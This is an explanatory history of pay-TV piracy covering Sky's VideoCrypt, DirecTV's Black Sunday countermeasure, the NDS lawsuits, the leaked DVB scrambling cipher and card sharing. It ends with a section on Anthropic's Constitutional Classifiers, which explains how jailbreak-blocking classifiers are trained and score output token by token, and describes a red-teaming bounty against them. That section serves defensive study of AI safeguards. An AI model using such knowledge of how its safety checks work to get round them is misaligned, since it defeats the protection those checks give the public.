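VideoCrypt's signal reached countries where the law often did not protect it. McCormac explains that a country generally protected the channels transmitted from its own territory. Selling a pirate Sky card was therefore illegal in Britain, but dealers elsewhere in Europe could often sell one openly. British law might not protect FilmNet, a foreign film channel, and Canal+ had already had the same problem in Belgium. Sky and FilmNet could each buy the rights to the same film for different countries, so a channel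 often had no right to sell subscriptions to the foreign viewers who wanted it.

Ireland was a particular problem for Sky, which had subscribers there. Sky sued an Irish seller for copying its card software but lost because it could not prove that the cloned card contained that software. Pirates then sold cards by mail order from Ireland to customers all over Europe.

One forger, Chris Cary, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card and sold the forgeries through a front company in Ireland. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in his Dublin sales office, and she copied documents showing that he ran the business from Britain. The British authorities did not want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. Cary later absconded from an open prison, and Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

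The European Union closed much of the legal gap with Directive 98/84/EC, which required member states to outlaw commercial pay-TV cloning by May 2000. Kuhn thought this law and the better chips together made another public break unlikely. The law and the chips arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### The switch to digital

Sky launched its digital service in October 1998 with a different conditional access system, VideoGuard. It planned to end analogue broadcasting by 31 December 2002, but customers switched faster than expected. The Media Leader's *Sky Ends Analogue* reports that only 145,000 analogue subscribers remained at the end of June 2001. To get them to switch, Sky offered a dish and box for £79 and dropped its usual requirement to connect the box to a telephone line, according to Clover's *Sky tempts analogue laggards* (2001). Energy Daily's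 *BSkyB Completes Analogue Switch-Off Ahead of Target* (2001) records that the last three analogue channels closed at 00:01 on 28 September 2001, after twelve years of service.

Sky had a good financial reason to hurry the analogue switch-off. The Media Leader's *BSkyB Seeks Early Analogue Switch Off* put the saving in transmission costs at up to £60 million, against £30 million in compensation to the satellite company SES-Astra for ending its contract early. Digital television also brought in money from interactive services and pay-per-view.

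Sky dropped VideoCrypt more because it was moving to digital than because of piracy. It had kept the system running through the worst years of piracy, and by 2001 nobody had publicly broken a Sky card for nearly six years. Piracy may still have been one reason to switch, since PCs could now restore the scrambled picture and only a different kind of signal would prevent that. The new system, VideoGuard, still relied on a smart card in the subscriber's home that pirates could attack, and they had already broken cards from the same supplier at DirecTV in the United States.

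## DirecTV's smart cards and the countermeasure of January 2001

DirecTV began selling satellite television to American homes in 1994. Its signal was digital from the start, so pirates attacked the smart card rather than the picture. NDS, Sky's supplier, also made DirecTV's cards and based the first on Sky's 09 card.

### Four generations of cards

Pirates soon broke that first card, known as the F card. It ran entirely on an ordinary microcontroller, so anyone who had its program could make a working copy on another chip.

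The H card came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999, according to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*. It had a custom chip that pirates could not easily copy, the same improvement that Sky had made with its 10 card. But pirates found they could rewrite the program on a genuine H card so that it opened every channel. They therefore needed genuine cards, and Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*, which reproduces a 2001 account sympathetic to the pirates, reports that H cards regularly sold on eBay for more than $400.

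The third card, the HU, resisted tampering better, though hacked versions were appearing for sale by January 2001. DirecTV also kept the H card working for customers who already had one, so a pirate with an H card didn't need to break the HU. The fourth card, the P4, followed in April 2002.

### The trade in hacked cards

DirecTV had no licence to sell its service in Canada, and in 2001 The Register reported that selling hacked DirecTV cards was not a crime there. Canadian dealers could therefore pay for research into the cards and sell the results openly, and many of their products ended up in the United States. The software that unlocked an H card was easy to find on the internet. Dealers made their money from cards, programming equipment and repairs.

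The best evidence on prices comes from an undercover operation by the US Customs Service. Its agents had been seizing more and more pirate cards at the Canadian border, and in September 1998 they began Operation Smartcard.net. They sold counterfeit cards through a website they set up, which carried a notice that unauthorised use was illegal. The Justice Department's *Undercover Customs Operation Results in Charges and Pleas* (2000) reports that by June 1999 they had sold 3,195 cards to dealers and 382 to individuals, for more than $516,000.

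That is an average of about $144 a card, while the black-market price was about $325 to $425. If individual buyers paid the black-market price, dealers paid roughly $110 to $125 and could resell the cards for about three times as much. DirecTV and NDS were helping the agents, and on 2 and 6 July DirecTV sent countermeasures that shut down every card the government had sold, along with most other known types of pirate card. Agents then carried out searches and interviewed more than 30 dealers. By August 2000 four people had pleaded guilty and prosecutors had charged six more.

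Hacked cards were a less clear bargain for viewers. A year or so after the January 2001 countermeasure, Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* put the price of a hacked card at $150 to $300, and a repair after a countermeasure could cost as much again. The article valued the stolen service at $50 a month, so a card paid for itself in three to six months, and each full-price repair added another three to six. Bob Scherman, who published the trade magazine *Satellite Business News*, thought buyers were deceiving themselves and could have bought the service legitimately for the same money.

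Scherman's argument depends on how often a card needed a paid repair. Hobbyists with their own equipment could download a fix, and according to the account on Coding Horror, new software usually appeared 10 or 15 minutes after DirecTV sent an update. People who had bought a card from a dealer had to send it back and pay. A countermeasure therefore cost these viewers money and brought dealers repair work, at least as long as customers thought another repair was worth it.

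Some pirates were also subscribers. Larry Rissler, the former FBI agent who ran DirecTV's anti-piracy office, said in NNBW's *DirecTV warns local customers to be weary* that they often paid for a minimum package and used an altered card to get the premium channels. Packages cost $19 to $85 a month, so someone who paid for the cheapest and watched the most expensive would save enough to cover a $300 card in about five months.

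### Black Sunday

DirecTV could rewrite its smart cards by satellite, through the receiver. In the 1990s it broadcast a program that searched H cards for pirate code and damaged the software on any card that had it. Pirates responded by locking their hacked cards so that the receiver could no longer write to them.

More than a year before the January 2001 countermeasure, DirecTV began using the pirates' write lock against them. It sent a few bytes to every H card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them. Legitimate cards took the update automatically, but pirates had to add the new bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. The Register counts 63 of these updates by the time they stopped in November 2000.

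Each update looked like useless data, but pirates copied it onto their cards because they couldn't watch without it. They saw only near the end that the updates together formed a working program. They analysed it and correctly predicted that it would let DirecTV disable their cards permanently.

Accounts differ on how long this took. Christopher Tarnovsky, a former pirate who worked for NDS, told *Wired* in 2008 that he had created the countermeasure and that it went out in about five dozen parts over two months. According to The Register, the updates started more than a year earlier. The account on Coding Horror may reconcile the two. It describes roughly monthly updates for a long time and then, from about September 2000, four or five at once almost every week, so most of the program could have arrived in the later batches.

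DirecTV sent the final command at 8:30 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. According to an analysis on a pirate website, the command wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory. The usual repair tools no longer worked on most of the affected cards. The first eight bytes of each disabled card read "GAME OVER". Pirates named the day Black Sunday.

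The same pirate could not understand why DirecTV had waited since November. The company didn't explain, and at first would not confirm a specific strike. It may have waited so that people who lost their free television that Sunday would have a week to subscribe before the Super Bowl.

### How many cards died, and for how long

DirecTV could not count the cards it had destroyed. Its receivers used the telephone line only to report billing information, and its spokesman Robert Mercer told Keough that the company had no way to tell whether someone was using a hacked card.

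Published estimates of how many cards the countermeasure disabled range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The Register, writing that week, said thousands. Coding Horror repeats an estimate of 100,000 cards, or 98% of the pirates' access to the signal. *Wired*'s article on Tarnovsky said tens of thousands, and Keough said hundreds of thousands. *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*, published by Next TV, cites a pirate website in British Columbia that estimated 75 to 80% of hacked cards. DirecTV's Bob Marsocci told Next TV that the countermeasure was "by far our most successful effort" but gave no number.

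A figure between tens of thousands and 100,000 seems most likely, since an account from the pirates' side and one based on the card maker's former engineer both support it. The 98% is harder to believe, because it would mean that only about 102,000 pirates existed before the strike. Scherman estimated a year or so later that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite television. His figure includes the rival service EchoStar, but piracy would still have had to recover very quickly for both numbers to be right. The strike also reportedly missed pirates who used a PC in place of a card.

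Many of the pirates it did hit regained service. One who had lost service told Next TV that a programmer was already testing a workaround. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that dozens of websites were soon advertising a "Black Sunday Fix". The fix needed a dedicated PC and more skill than an ordinary hacked card, which probably put off some casual viewers. The operator of one site expected the fix to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting to H cards.

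DirecTV did not expect the effect to last either. "It's a short-term solution," Mercer told Keough, adding that the hackers were resourceful and would find a way around it. The company had good reason to think so, because its countermeasures of July 1999 had shut down most known pirate cards, yet eighteen months later enough hacked H cards were in use to make Black Sunday worthwhile.

### The card swap of 2002

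A countermeasure left the H card in use, along with the flaws that let pirates rewrite it. To remove those flaws, DirecTV had to replace the cards. It could then stop sending the signals that the old cards needed.

DirecTV began mailing the P4 card in April 2002. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that the company planned to send more than 15 million cards to its more than 10 million customers within six months. Each card cost less than $10, and the executive Dave Baylor put the total cost, including postage, printing and customer support, at "several tens of millions of dollars". If that meant $50 million, the swap cost about $5 per customer, a small fraction of what General Instrument had paid to replace whole boxes.

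A card swap depends partly on the customer, who may throw the envelope away or put the card in the wrong receiver. DirecTV tested its instructions on focus groups, set aside a channel to demonstrate the procedure and showed on-screen reminders. Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) says customers had three weeks to activate the new card after receiving it.

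DirecTV spent much longer than six months replacing older cards. In early 2004, the company reported in its annual filing to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*, 2004) that it was still supplying more advanced cards and expected to finish by the end of June. The first mailing may have been slow, or there may have been a second round for customers with HU cards.

DirecTV also decided to take over designing its cards from NDS. Baylor explained that an in-house team could start on the next card without first asking a supplier for changes and negotiating a fee. This suggests the company expected to need more new cards. In its 2003 *Form S-4*, a filing for investors, DirecTV admitted that pirates had compromised its cards and did not guarantee that a new one would stay secure. The company said it aimed to make theft "commercially impractical or uneconomical", which is close to what the European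 Broadcasting Union's engineers had recommended in 1995.

### Suing the buyers

Early anti-piracy cases in the United States had mostly targeted people who made or sold equipment. DirecTV began to pursue the buyers as well. When it raided a distributor under a civil court order, it took the customer list and wrote to the people on it, demanding that they hand over their devices, promise not to steal the signal again and pay about $2,400. Mercer said this was what the top 10% of DirecTV's legitimate subscribers paid in a year. The average subscriber paid about $720 in 2002, according to the company's 2004 annual report.

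When Keough wrote, DirecTV had filed just over 100 suits against individuals that year. Scherman thought DirecTV was only trying to send a message, because no company could afford to pursue 100,000 consumers. But by June 2004 it had sent more than 170,000 demand letters and filed more than 24,000 federal lawsuits, according to *DirecTV to Narrow Anti-Piracy Campaign* (2004) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign. If even a tenth of the people who got letters paid $2,400, DirecTV collected about $41 million, comparable to the cost of the card swap.

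A customer list shows who bought a device but not what they did with it. Smart card readers and programmers have ordinary uses in computer security and research. EFF and a Stanford law clinic heard from hundreds of worried buyers, and after talks with the two organizations, DirecTV promised in June 2004 to stop suing people just for owning general-purpose equipment. It kept the right to pursue buyers of "unloopers" and "bootloaders", which people mostly used to revive cards that a countermeasure had disabled. That same week, a federal appeals court ruled in *DirecTV v. Treworgy* that the company could not sue someone just for possessing a device.

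DirecTV also wanted larger damages from the people it could sue. Under American communications law, a person who received the signal without permission owed $1,000 to $10,000 for each violation. A person who made, assembled, modified or sold pirate equipment owed $10,000 to $100,000. DirecTV argued that viewers belonged in the second group too, because they "modified" a card when they reprogrammed it and "assembled" a pirate device when they put the card into the receiver.

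The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, rejected this in *DirecTV, Inc. v. Huynh* (2007). The two defendants had each bought one unlooper and had not answered the lawsuits. DirecTV was asking for $20,000 from each. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority over Judge Siler's dissent, pointed out that nobody could watch with a hacked card without putting it into a receiver. If doing so counted as assembly, every such viewer would be liable as a manufacturer and the lower level of damages would have no purpose.

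The argument about modification failed because the higher penalties applied to someone who modified a device that was "primarily of assistance" in piracy, and DirecTV's access card was meant to prevent it. Judge Fletcher relied on a 1995 case in which a Canadian broadcaster had sued General Instrument for selling VideoCipher II boxes that pirates then altered. The court held in that case that a security product does not become a piracy device just because pirates tamper with it.

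*Huynh* limited the damages but did not make it legal to watch DirecTV without paying. The lower courts had already found both defendants liable under the federal Wiretap Act, which Congress had extended to electronic communications in 1986, and the appeal left those judgments in place. EFF's *Court Blocks DirecTV's Heavy-Handed Legal Tactics* welcomed the ruling mainly because it protected researchers who take such equipment apart.

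Other courts disagreed about the higher penalties. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had refused to exempt individual users from them in *DirecTV Inc. v. Robson* (Higginbotham, 2005). But it had rejected DirecTV's claim that Robson intercepted its signal, because two pirate devices, with no sign of a dish and receiver, did not prove that anyone had watched anything. In 2008 DirecTV asked the Supreme Court to overturn *Huynh*, but the Ninth Circuit was still applying it that September.

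*DirecTV, Inc. v. Webb* (Clifton, 2008) shows how much a viewer could still owe. Scott Webb bought a DirecTV system in 1999, never activated it, and later bought 57 pirate devices. In January 2001 his girlfriend called customer service about a "malfunction" that had occurred the day after Black Sunday. The court cancelled a $10,000 award under the *Huynh* rule but upheld $123,700 for 1,237 days of illegal viewing. Webb argued that he could not have watched after Black Sunday because the countermeasure would have disabled his equipment. The court was unconvinced because he had kept all of it and offered no proof that the damage was permanent.

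### Whether the later cards held

Mass piracy of DirecTV did fade. Zetter wrote in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (2008) that satellite piracy had "greatly diminished" from its peak seven to ten years earlier, between about 1998 and 2001. By 2008, DirecTV had more than 17 million American subscribers. The simplest explanation is that pirates never broke the later cards on a large scale.

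This claim is wrong, or at least too strong, for the HU card, because hacked versions were on the market before Black Sunday. It is more plausible for the P4 and its successors. Pirates had sold hacked H cards openly on websites, in classified advertisements and at trade shows, so a similar trade in P4 cards would have been hard to miss. Neither DirecTV's filings nor Zetter's article describes one.

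However, the filings don't rule out a smaller break. The 2003 document says pirates had compromised DirecTV's cards but doesn't specify which generations, and it calls the P4 only a significant improvement. DirecTV's *Form 10-K* (2005) still lists signal theft as a risk and describes the company as sending out more advanced cards, though firms often repeat such warnings from year to year. A private break of the P4 could also have stayed secret, as breaks of Sky's later cards reportedly did.

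The P4 probably wasn't the only cause of the decline either. It arrived while DirecTV was raiding distributors and starting to sue their customers, so dealers were losing stock and buyers now risked a lawsuit. But ending the H signal, unlike suing, would disable every hacked H card, including those whose owners DirecTV never found.

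## When card code and a broadcast cipher became public

The pirates who worked out the algorithm on Sky's 10 card kept it to themselves, and Sky lost little from the break. But technical information about Canal+'s cards in Europe appeared on the internet in March 1999, and information about EchoStar's cards in the United States followed in December 2000. Both companies later sued NDS, which made the cards for Sky and DirecTV, and accused it of being behind the leaks. In 2002 the design of a cipher that digital broadcasters around the world used to scramble their pictures also became public, but that leak did much less harm.

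### The Canal+ card code

By the late 1990s Canal+ was making digital smart cards for its own channels and other broadcasters. According to Out-Law's *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*, 12.5 million set-top boxes worldwide used Canal+'s technology in 2002, and 27 million used NDS's.

On 26 March 1999 a Canadian hacker posted a file containing code from the Canal+ card on DR7.com, a piracy website. By late 1999 counterfeit cards had flooded Italy, where Canal+ ran the broadcaster Telepiu. *Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers* (Chenoweth, 2002) reports that by mid-2001 Gilles Kaehlin, the head of security at Canal+, believed he had traced the counterfeits to this file.

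Canal+ sued NDS in federal court in California in March 2002, alleging racketeering and copyright violation. It claimed that NDS engineers in Israel had broken the card's code in 1998, and that NDS had then published the code on websites that counterfeiters used. Canal+ estimated its damages at more than $1 billion and asked the court to triple them, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus*. NDS had a possible motive, since News Corporation owned about 80% of it and was the main shareholder in Sky, which competed with broadcasters that used Canal+ cards.

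The strongest evidence came from Oliver Kommerling, a chip security specialist who had helped NDS set up its laboratory in Haifa. He swore that in early 1999 he received a written summary of the Canal+ code, which the Haifa laboratory had extracted from a card. He later recognised the file on DR7.com as the same code. His account was first-hand evidence that NDS had the code before the public did, but he could only repeat what NDS employees had told him about how the file reached the website.

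Two other witnesses pointed to Christopher Tarnovsky, the former pirate who worked for NDS. Jan Saggiori, a hacker in Geneva, lost part of the file while downloading it and asked Tarnovsky to get the missing piece from the website's owner. Saggiori produced an email in which Tarnovsky apparently sent it two days after the posting. If genuine, the email shows that Tarnovsky could get the file, but not that he had supplied it for the posting. Kaehlin swore that Tarnovsky had told him NDS was responsible, through what Kaehlin called a "non-verbal method of communication". An NDS colleague said in an affidavit that Tarnovsky denied supplying the file. Chenoweth adds that even if Tarnovsky had supplied it, Canal+ would have had to prove that NDS's managers told him to.

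NDS said it took rivals' cards apart to understand how they worked and to improve its own, but it denied distributing what it learned (Orwall, 2002, *NDS Denies Counterfeiting Charges By Canal Plus, Plans Countersuit*). Its chief executive, Abe Peled, said Canal+ had admitted in merger talks that it also extracted code from competitors' cards, which Canal+ flatly denied.

Peled also argued that Canal+ had only itself to blame. He said pirates had targeted its card early in 1998 and succeeded without help, and that Canal+ had no effective countermeasures. "All smart cards can be hacked if left in the field long enough," he said, so NDS planned to replace its own regularly.

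No court decided who was right. Vivendi, which controlled Canal+, agreed to drop the case when it negotiated an Italian pay-TV deal with News Corporation. WARC (2002) reports that a Malaysian broadcaster, Measat, tried to join the suit, which might have kept the case going. But Canal+ dropped the suit after News Corporation and Telecom Italia had completed their purchase of Telepiu, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*. The deal is enough to explain the withdrawal, so we can infer little from it about the strength of the evidence.

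Canal+ said that a laboratory had the code in 1998 but that the flood of counterfeits came in the months after the code was posted. If so, the dates suggest that extracting the code did little damage until anyone could download it. If Peled was right that pirates had already succeeded in 1998, the counterfeits might have come anyway. Even then, a free file would have allowed counterfeiting by dealers who could program a card but couldn't extract the secrets from one.

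### ITV Digital's collapse

ONdigital, later renamed ITV Digital, was one of the broadcasters using Canal+ cards. The British television companies Carlton and Granada launched it in 1998 as a rival to Sky, and it closed in May 2002. Its former chief technical officer, Simon Dore, later called piracy "the killer blow for the business".

Dore was speaking to the BBC's *Panorama* programme, which in March 2012 accused NDS of sabotaging ITV Digital. The BBC's *News Corporation firm NDS accused of ITV Digital hack* reports the claims of Lee Gibling, who ran a piracy website called The House of Ill Compute. Gibling said that NDS paid for the site, gave him the ITV Digital codes and told him to spread them as widely as possible. When ITV Digital sent countermeasures, the site helped people get their pirate cards working again.

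NDS had already confirmed in 2002 that its British security chief, Ray Adams, had paid several thousand pounds into the bank account of the man who ran the site. The company said it had used the site only to gather intelligence on hackers, and Adams said he had not known that the Canal+ codes were on it. *Panorama* obtained internal documents showing that an NDS expert had passed a hacked code to Adams and a colleague. NDS replied that every company in its business ends up with such codes as part of fighting piracy.

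Much of the dispute was about whether the BBC had removed ">" symbols from an email. Peled accused it of doing so, and said the symbols would have shown that NDS staff were forwarding the email internally as part of an investigation. The BBC denied altering the email and stood by the programme. TV Technology doubted, in *NDS hits back against BBC over hacking*, that anyone could settle the question so long after the events.

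Whoever leaked the codes, piracy alone probably did not cause ITV Digital's collapse. The company had about one million paying subscribers, and about 100,000 people were using pirate cards. Even if all of them had subscribed instead, the company would have had only about a tenth more customers. TV Technology thought the poor quality of the service and the near absence of premium programmes mattered more, and blamed the lack of premium programmes partly on legitimate competition from Sky.

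ITV Digital claimed to have lost £100 million to piracy, or £1,000 for each pirate card. If the cards came into use around the end of 1999, that is about £37 a month until March 2002, when the press reported the figure. For the claim to hold, nearly all the pirates must have been willing to pay about that much for more than two years. A smaller loss could still have hurt a company that was already struggling, so Kyiv Post's *Murdoch to hit back hard on piracy allegations* is more defensible in reporting that piracy "contributed to" the collapse.

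### EchoStar's suit against NDS

EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network satellite service, was DirecTV's main American competitor. Its cards came from NagraStar, a joint venture with the Swiss company Kudelski. EchoStar and NagraStar sued NDS in 2003, alleging that it had broken their card and arranged for the information to appear online in December 2000. They said the resulting piracy had forced them to replace nine million cards for more than $94.6 million, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Television Provider Winning $1,591.38 From A Jury And A Court Injunction*. That is about $10.50 a card, roughly twice what DirecTV's 2002 swap probably cost per customer. However, EchoStar was claiming damages, so it had an incentive to estimate its costs high.

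This case, unlike the Canal+ one, reached a jury, in a trial that began on 9 April 2008 and took about four weeks. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports testimony confirming that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse engineered satellite cards. Both sides had dealings with former pirates. NagraStar's chief executive testified that the company was paying a Canadian former pirate to set up an anti-piracy laboratory, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

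The jury found that NDS was not responsible for the internet posting. Judge David Carter set out the rest of the verdict in an amended final judgment, *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2012). NDS won on the claims of racketeering and of violating the federal law against bypassing copy protection, while EchoStar won on claims under the Communications Act and two sections of the California Penal Code.

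EchoStar's three wins rested on one small incident in November 2000, when Tarnovsky received EchoStar's signal without permission while testing a piracy method for NDS. The *Permanent Injunction* from the US District Court for the Central District of California barred NDS from doing this again. It also noted that both sides admitted to such testing and had indicated that it was pervasive in their industry.

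EchoStar had sought up to $2 billion. The jury assessed its actual losses from the test at $45.69, which the law tripled to $137.07. With $1,500 in statutory damages and $284.94 in restitution, NDS owed a total of $1,922.01.

Both sides declared victory. André Kudelski said the jury had confirmed that NDS pirated Dish Network's signals, according to the Kudelski Group. That was true of the November test, which had nothing to do with the mass piracy EchoStar had sued over. NDS said the verdict validated its view that Kudelski's inferior technology had caused that piracy. The verdict did not establish this, because the jury could clear NDS of the posting without deciding whether EchoStar's cards were any good.

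The two sides had spent almost $40 million on lawyers, and their dispute over who should pay lasted longer than the trial. Carter awarded fees to both, with EchoStar getting about $4 million more than NDS. The Ninth Circuit reversed this in August 2010 because the suit had been about the December posting and EchoStar had lost on that issue, as California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee-Shifting Statutes* explains. It ordered EchoStar to pay NDS $17.9 million in fees. In January 2012 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, and Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation* reports that EchoStar then paid $18.9 million to end it.

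The verdict did not settle who had posted the information or how much damage it did. According to Chenoweth, a wave of piracy had already hit Kudelski's system around 1998, so the posting cannot explain all of EchoStar's losses. But it may have turned a problem the company could tolerate into one that required nine million new cards.

### The DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm

Canal+ and EchoStar had lost secrets stored in their own cards. The cipher that scrambled the picture was usually a separate part of the system. Many digital broadcasters used the Common Scrambling Algorithm, adopted in 1994 by the DVB Consortium, an industry group that sets digital television standards.

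The consortium kept the algorithm confidential by requiring manufacturers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the details. The agreement also prohibited them from implementing the cipher in software. *Brute-force Attacks on DVB-CSA1 using a low-cost FPGA-Cluster* (Daktylidis, 2017) describes how outsiders had pieced together part of the structure from a patent application and a technical specification. In the autumn of 2002, someone released a Windows program that contained the whole cipher. Others quickly took the program apart and recovered the missing details, including the substitution tables the cipher uses to replace one value with another.

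The cipher encrypts the data twice, using the same 64-bit control word as the key both times. First, a block cipher encrypts the data in 64-bit blocks, chaining each block to its neighbour so that identical blocks look different once encrypted. A stream cipher then generates a sequence of bits that the scrambler combines with the block cipher's output.

In most systems, two of the eight bytes in a 64-bit control word were checksums calculated from the other six. That left 48 unknown bits, so an attacker had about 281 trillion (2^48) keys to try, 65,536 times fewer than the 2^64 possible if all 64 bits were unknown.

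With the design public, Erik Tews, Julian Wälde and Michael Weiner found an attack in 2011 that used a rainbow table, a large precomputed table that saves most of the work of searching for each new key. The table took up eight terabytes, and *Copyright and DRM* describes the attack as "barely practical" at the time.

Daktylidis tried the more direct method of testing every key, using 36 reconfigurable chips. Finding one control word took about an hour and a half. Broadcasters usually changed the control word every 10 to 120 seconds, so his machine was between 45 and 540 times too slow to keep up. Unscrambling a recording of a one-hour programme would have taken roughly two days to three weeks. Daktylidis concluded that keeping pace with the broadcast would take more hardware than a casual attacker could get.

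His result would be more worrying for a broadcaster that kept the same control word for hours. Changing it regularly protected other broadcasters, and they could do this through their conditional access systems without altering the scrambling chips in people's homes. For fifteen years after its design leaked, the cipher therefore roughly met Kerckhoffs's requirement, even though its key was uncomfortably short.

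The industry was slow to replace the leaked cipher. The DVB Consortium adopted a successor with a 128-bit key in 2007. The European standards body ETSI explained that the original had been meant to last at least ten years and that computers had since become faster. But Daktylidis found in 2017 that hardly anyone was using the successor and that the leaked cipher still protected most DVB broadcasts. An operator would be very unlikely to keep a smart card in service for fifteen years after its code and keys had appeared on a website.

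The successor combines a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a public cipher, with a second cipher that the consortium again keeps confidential. The second cipher has "emulation resistant" in its name, and the old agreement had banned software versions, so the main purpose of secrecy may have been to control who could build a receiver. The 2002 leak weakened that control because anyone could then write a program that unscrambled the picture. The program still needed control words, but pirates found an easier way to get them than by searching for them.

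### Card sharing over the internet

In the 1990s hobbyists recorded VideoCrypt's control words and swapped them as files, to unscramble programmes they had taped. Permanent internet connections allowed pirates to share control words live. The American ruling in *Dish Network L.L.C. et al v. Dillion et al* describes how a pirate's server sends control words, often taken from a paid subscription, to people who have loaded piracy software onto their receivers. Some of these receivers were designed for free satellite channels and had an internet connection added.

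Control words take up eight bytes every ten seconds, or only 2,880 bytes an hour, so one paid card could supply many homes. The Conversation's *Pay-TV smartcard hacking* estimated that card sharing was spreading the cost of one subscription among tens or hundreds of viewers.

A stronger cipher makes no difference to key sharing, because the server sends out the right key whatever its length. Changing the control word more often is a good defence against searching for the key, but it does not stop sharing. New cards do not stop it either, as with VideoCrypt.

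An operator that identifies the card behind a server can cut it off, and good key management makes this efficient. EuroCrypt, the hybrid system with a published design, for example, arranged subscribers as the leaves of a binary tree, with a group key at each branching point. Each card held only the keys on its own path to the top. To exclude one card, the operator sent a new master key encrypted under group keys that the card did not have.

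A tree for ten million subscribers needs 24 levels, because 2^23 is only about 8.4 million and 2^24 is about 16.8 million. At about two messages per level, the operator can replace the master key for everyone except the excluded card in about 48 messages. *Copyright and DRM* gives the total as fewer than fifty. At ten messages a second, that takes about five seconds.

Finding the right card is harder, because nothing in a control word shows which card it came from. The operator has to identify the card some other way, such as by investigating the people who run the server.

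Sources differ on how much digital television piracy came from card sharing. *Copyright and DRM* says that piracy of DVB systems up to 2020 seems to have involved cloned cards. The Dish Network ruling lists both cloning and card sharing, and The Conversation treats card sharing as common. The balance probably varied between countries and over time, as operators introduced cards that were harder to clone. The exact shares matter little for judging the 2002 leak, because neither method involved breaking the cipher.

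### A system that held for more than fifteen years

Peled's remark that any card will be broken if it stays in use long enough doesn't specify how long. Sky's 09 card lasted a few months, but a conditional access system in millions of North American cable and satellite boxes apparently went more than fifteen years without a known break. Chris Gerlinsky's 2016 talk, *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, described how he broke it.

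Some of the system's security features were nearly twenty years old by then, about the same age as DirecTV's H card. Like the makers of Sky's 10 card, the designers had added custom hardware to slow down anyone copying the chip. They also kept secret keys in battery-powered memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, so an attacker who opens the chip carelessly may destroy the keys.

Gerlinsky got past these defences by combining laboratory work on the chips with a long study of their software and custom circuits. He extracted the code and keys, and produced a program that could do the security chip's job for both cable and satellite television.

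It is harder to say why nobody had done this publicly before. The hardware may have been good enough to deter pirates, or they may have had easier targets in DirecTV and EchoStar. A pirate group may also have broken the system privately and kept quiet, as Kuhn believed specialists did with Sky's 11 and 12 cards. The first two explanations reinforce each other, because pirates have less reason to attack even a breakable system when others are easier to break.

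Fifteen years is still a remarkably long time for a secret to last in a box that anyone could buy and open. It was long enough for the equipment to pay for itself many times over and for the cost of repair to change. By 2020, according to *Copyright and DRM*, set-top boxes had become so cheap that manufacturers often soldered the smart card to the circuit board and operators replaced the whole box after a break, which General Instrument had once done at great expense.

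### Restreaming the picture

Every receiver has to unscramble the picture before anyone can watch it. A pirate with an ordinary subscription can capture the unscrambled picture and send it over the internet, even if nobody has broken the conditional access system. The people who receive it need no dish, card or control words.

Restreaming takes far more bandwidth than card sharing. An hour of video at five megabits a second comes to 2.25 gigabytes, nearly 800,000 times as much data as an hour of control words. On slow connections it made sense to send only the control words and let each viewer's receiver get the picture from the satellite. Fast broadband made restreaming practical, and it also works on televisions and phones that can't use a shared control word.

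Broadband changed the legitimate business too. In the United States, cable and satellite pay-TV peaked in 2008 at 75% of households, before Netflix and other online subscription services began to displace it. Unlike a satellite broadcaster, an online service can refuse to send anything to an account that has stopped paying, because it has a two-way connection to each customer, but it still has to show the picture to customers who pay. During the 2012 controversy over NDS, The Conversation pointed out that anyone who wanted a programme for free would find it much easier to download a copy than to hack a smart card.

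## Safety classifiers whose design was published

Pay-TV operators usually tried to keep the workings of their cards secret, but people opened the cards and learned how they worked. Anthropic instead published the design of its main defence against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes how the company trains separate AI models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

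### From written rules to a classifier

The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. The chemical-weapons list forbids help with acquiring or producing the most dangerous chemicals, and allows high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post for general readers, gives recipes for mustard as an example of what is allowed and recipes for mustard gas as an example of what is forbidden.

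A language model then writes many requests and answers for every topic on the list. Anthropic uses a model without refusal training because an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. Other programs translate the examples, reword them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers.

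The 2025 system had two classifiers, each of them a language model. One checked the user's request. The other checked Claude's answer as it appeared, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and could stop it partway. After each token t it estimated the probability p_t that the full answer would be harmful. Because the system can't take back a decision to stop, the researchers gradually shifted the training towards the highest estimate so far:

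score after token T = max(p_1, p_2, ..., p_T).

The system stopped showing the user the answer once the score passed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 jailbreak attempts, it stopped too late in about 1.2%.

### The first bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

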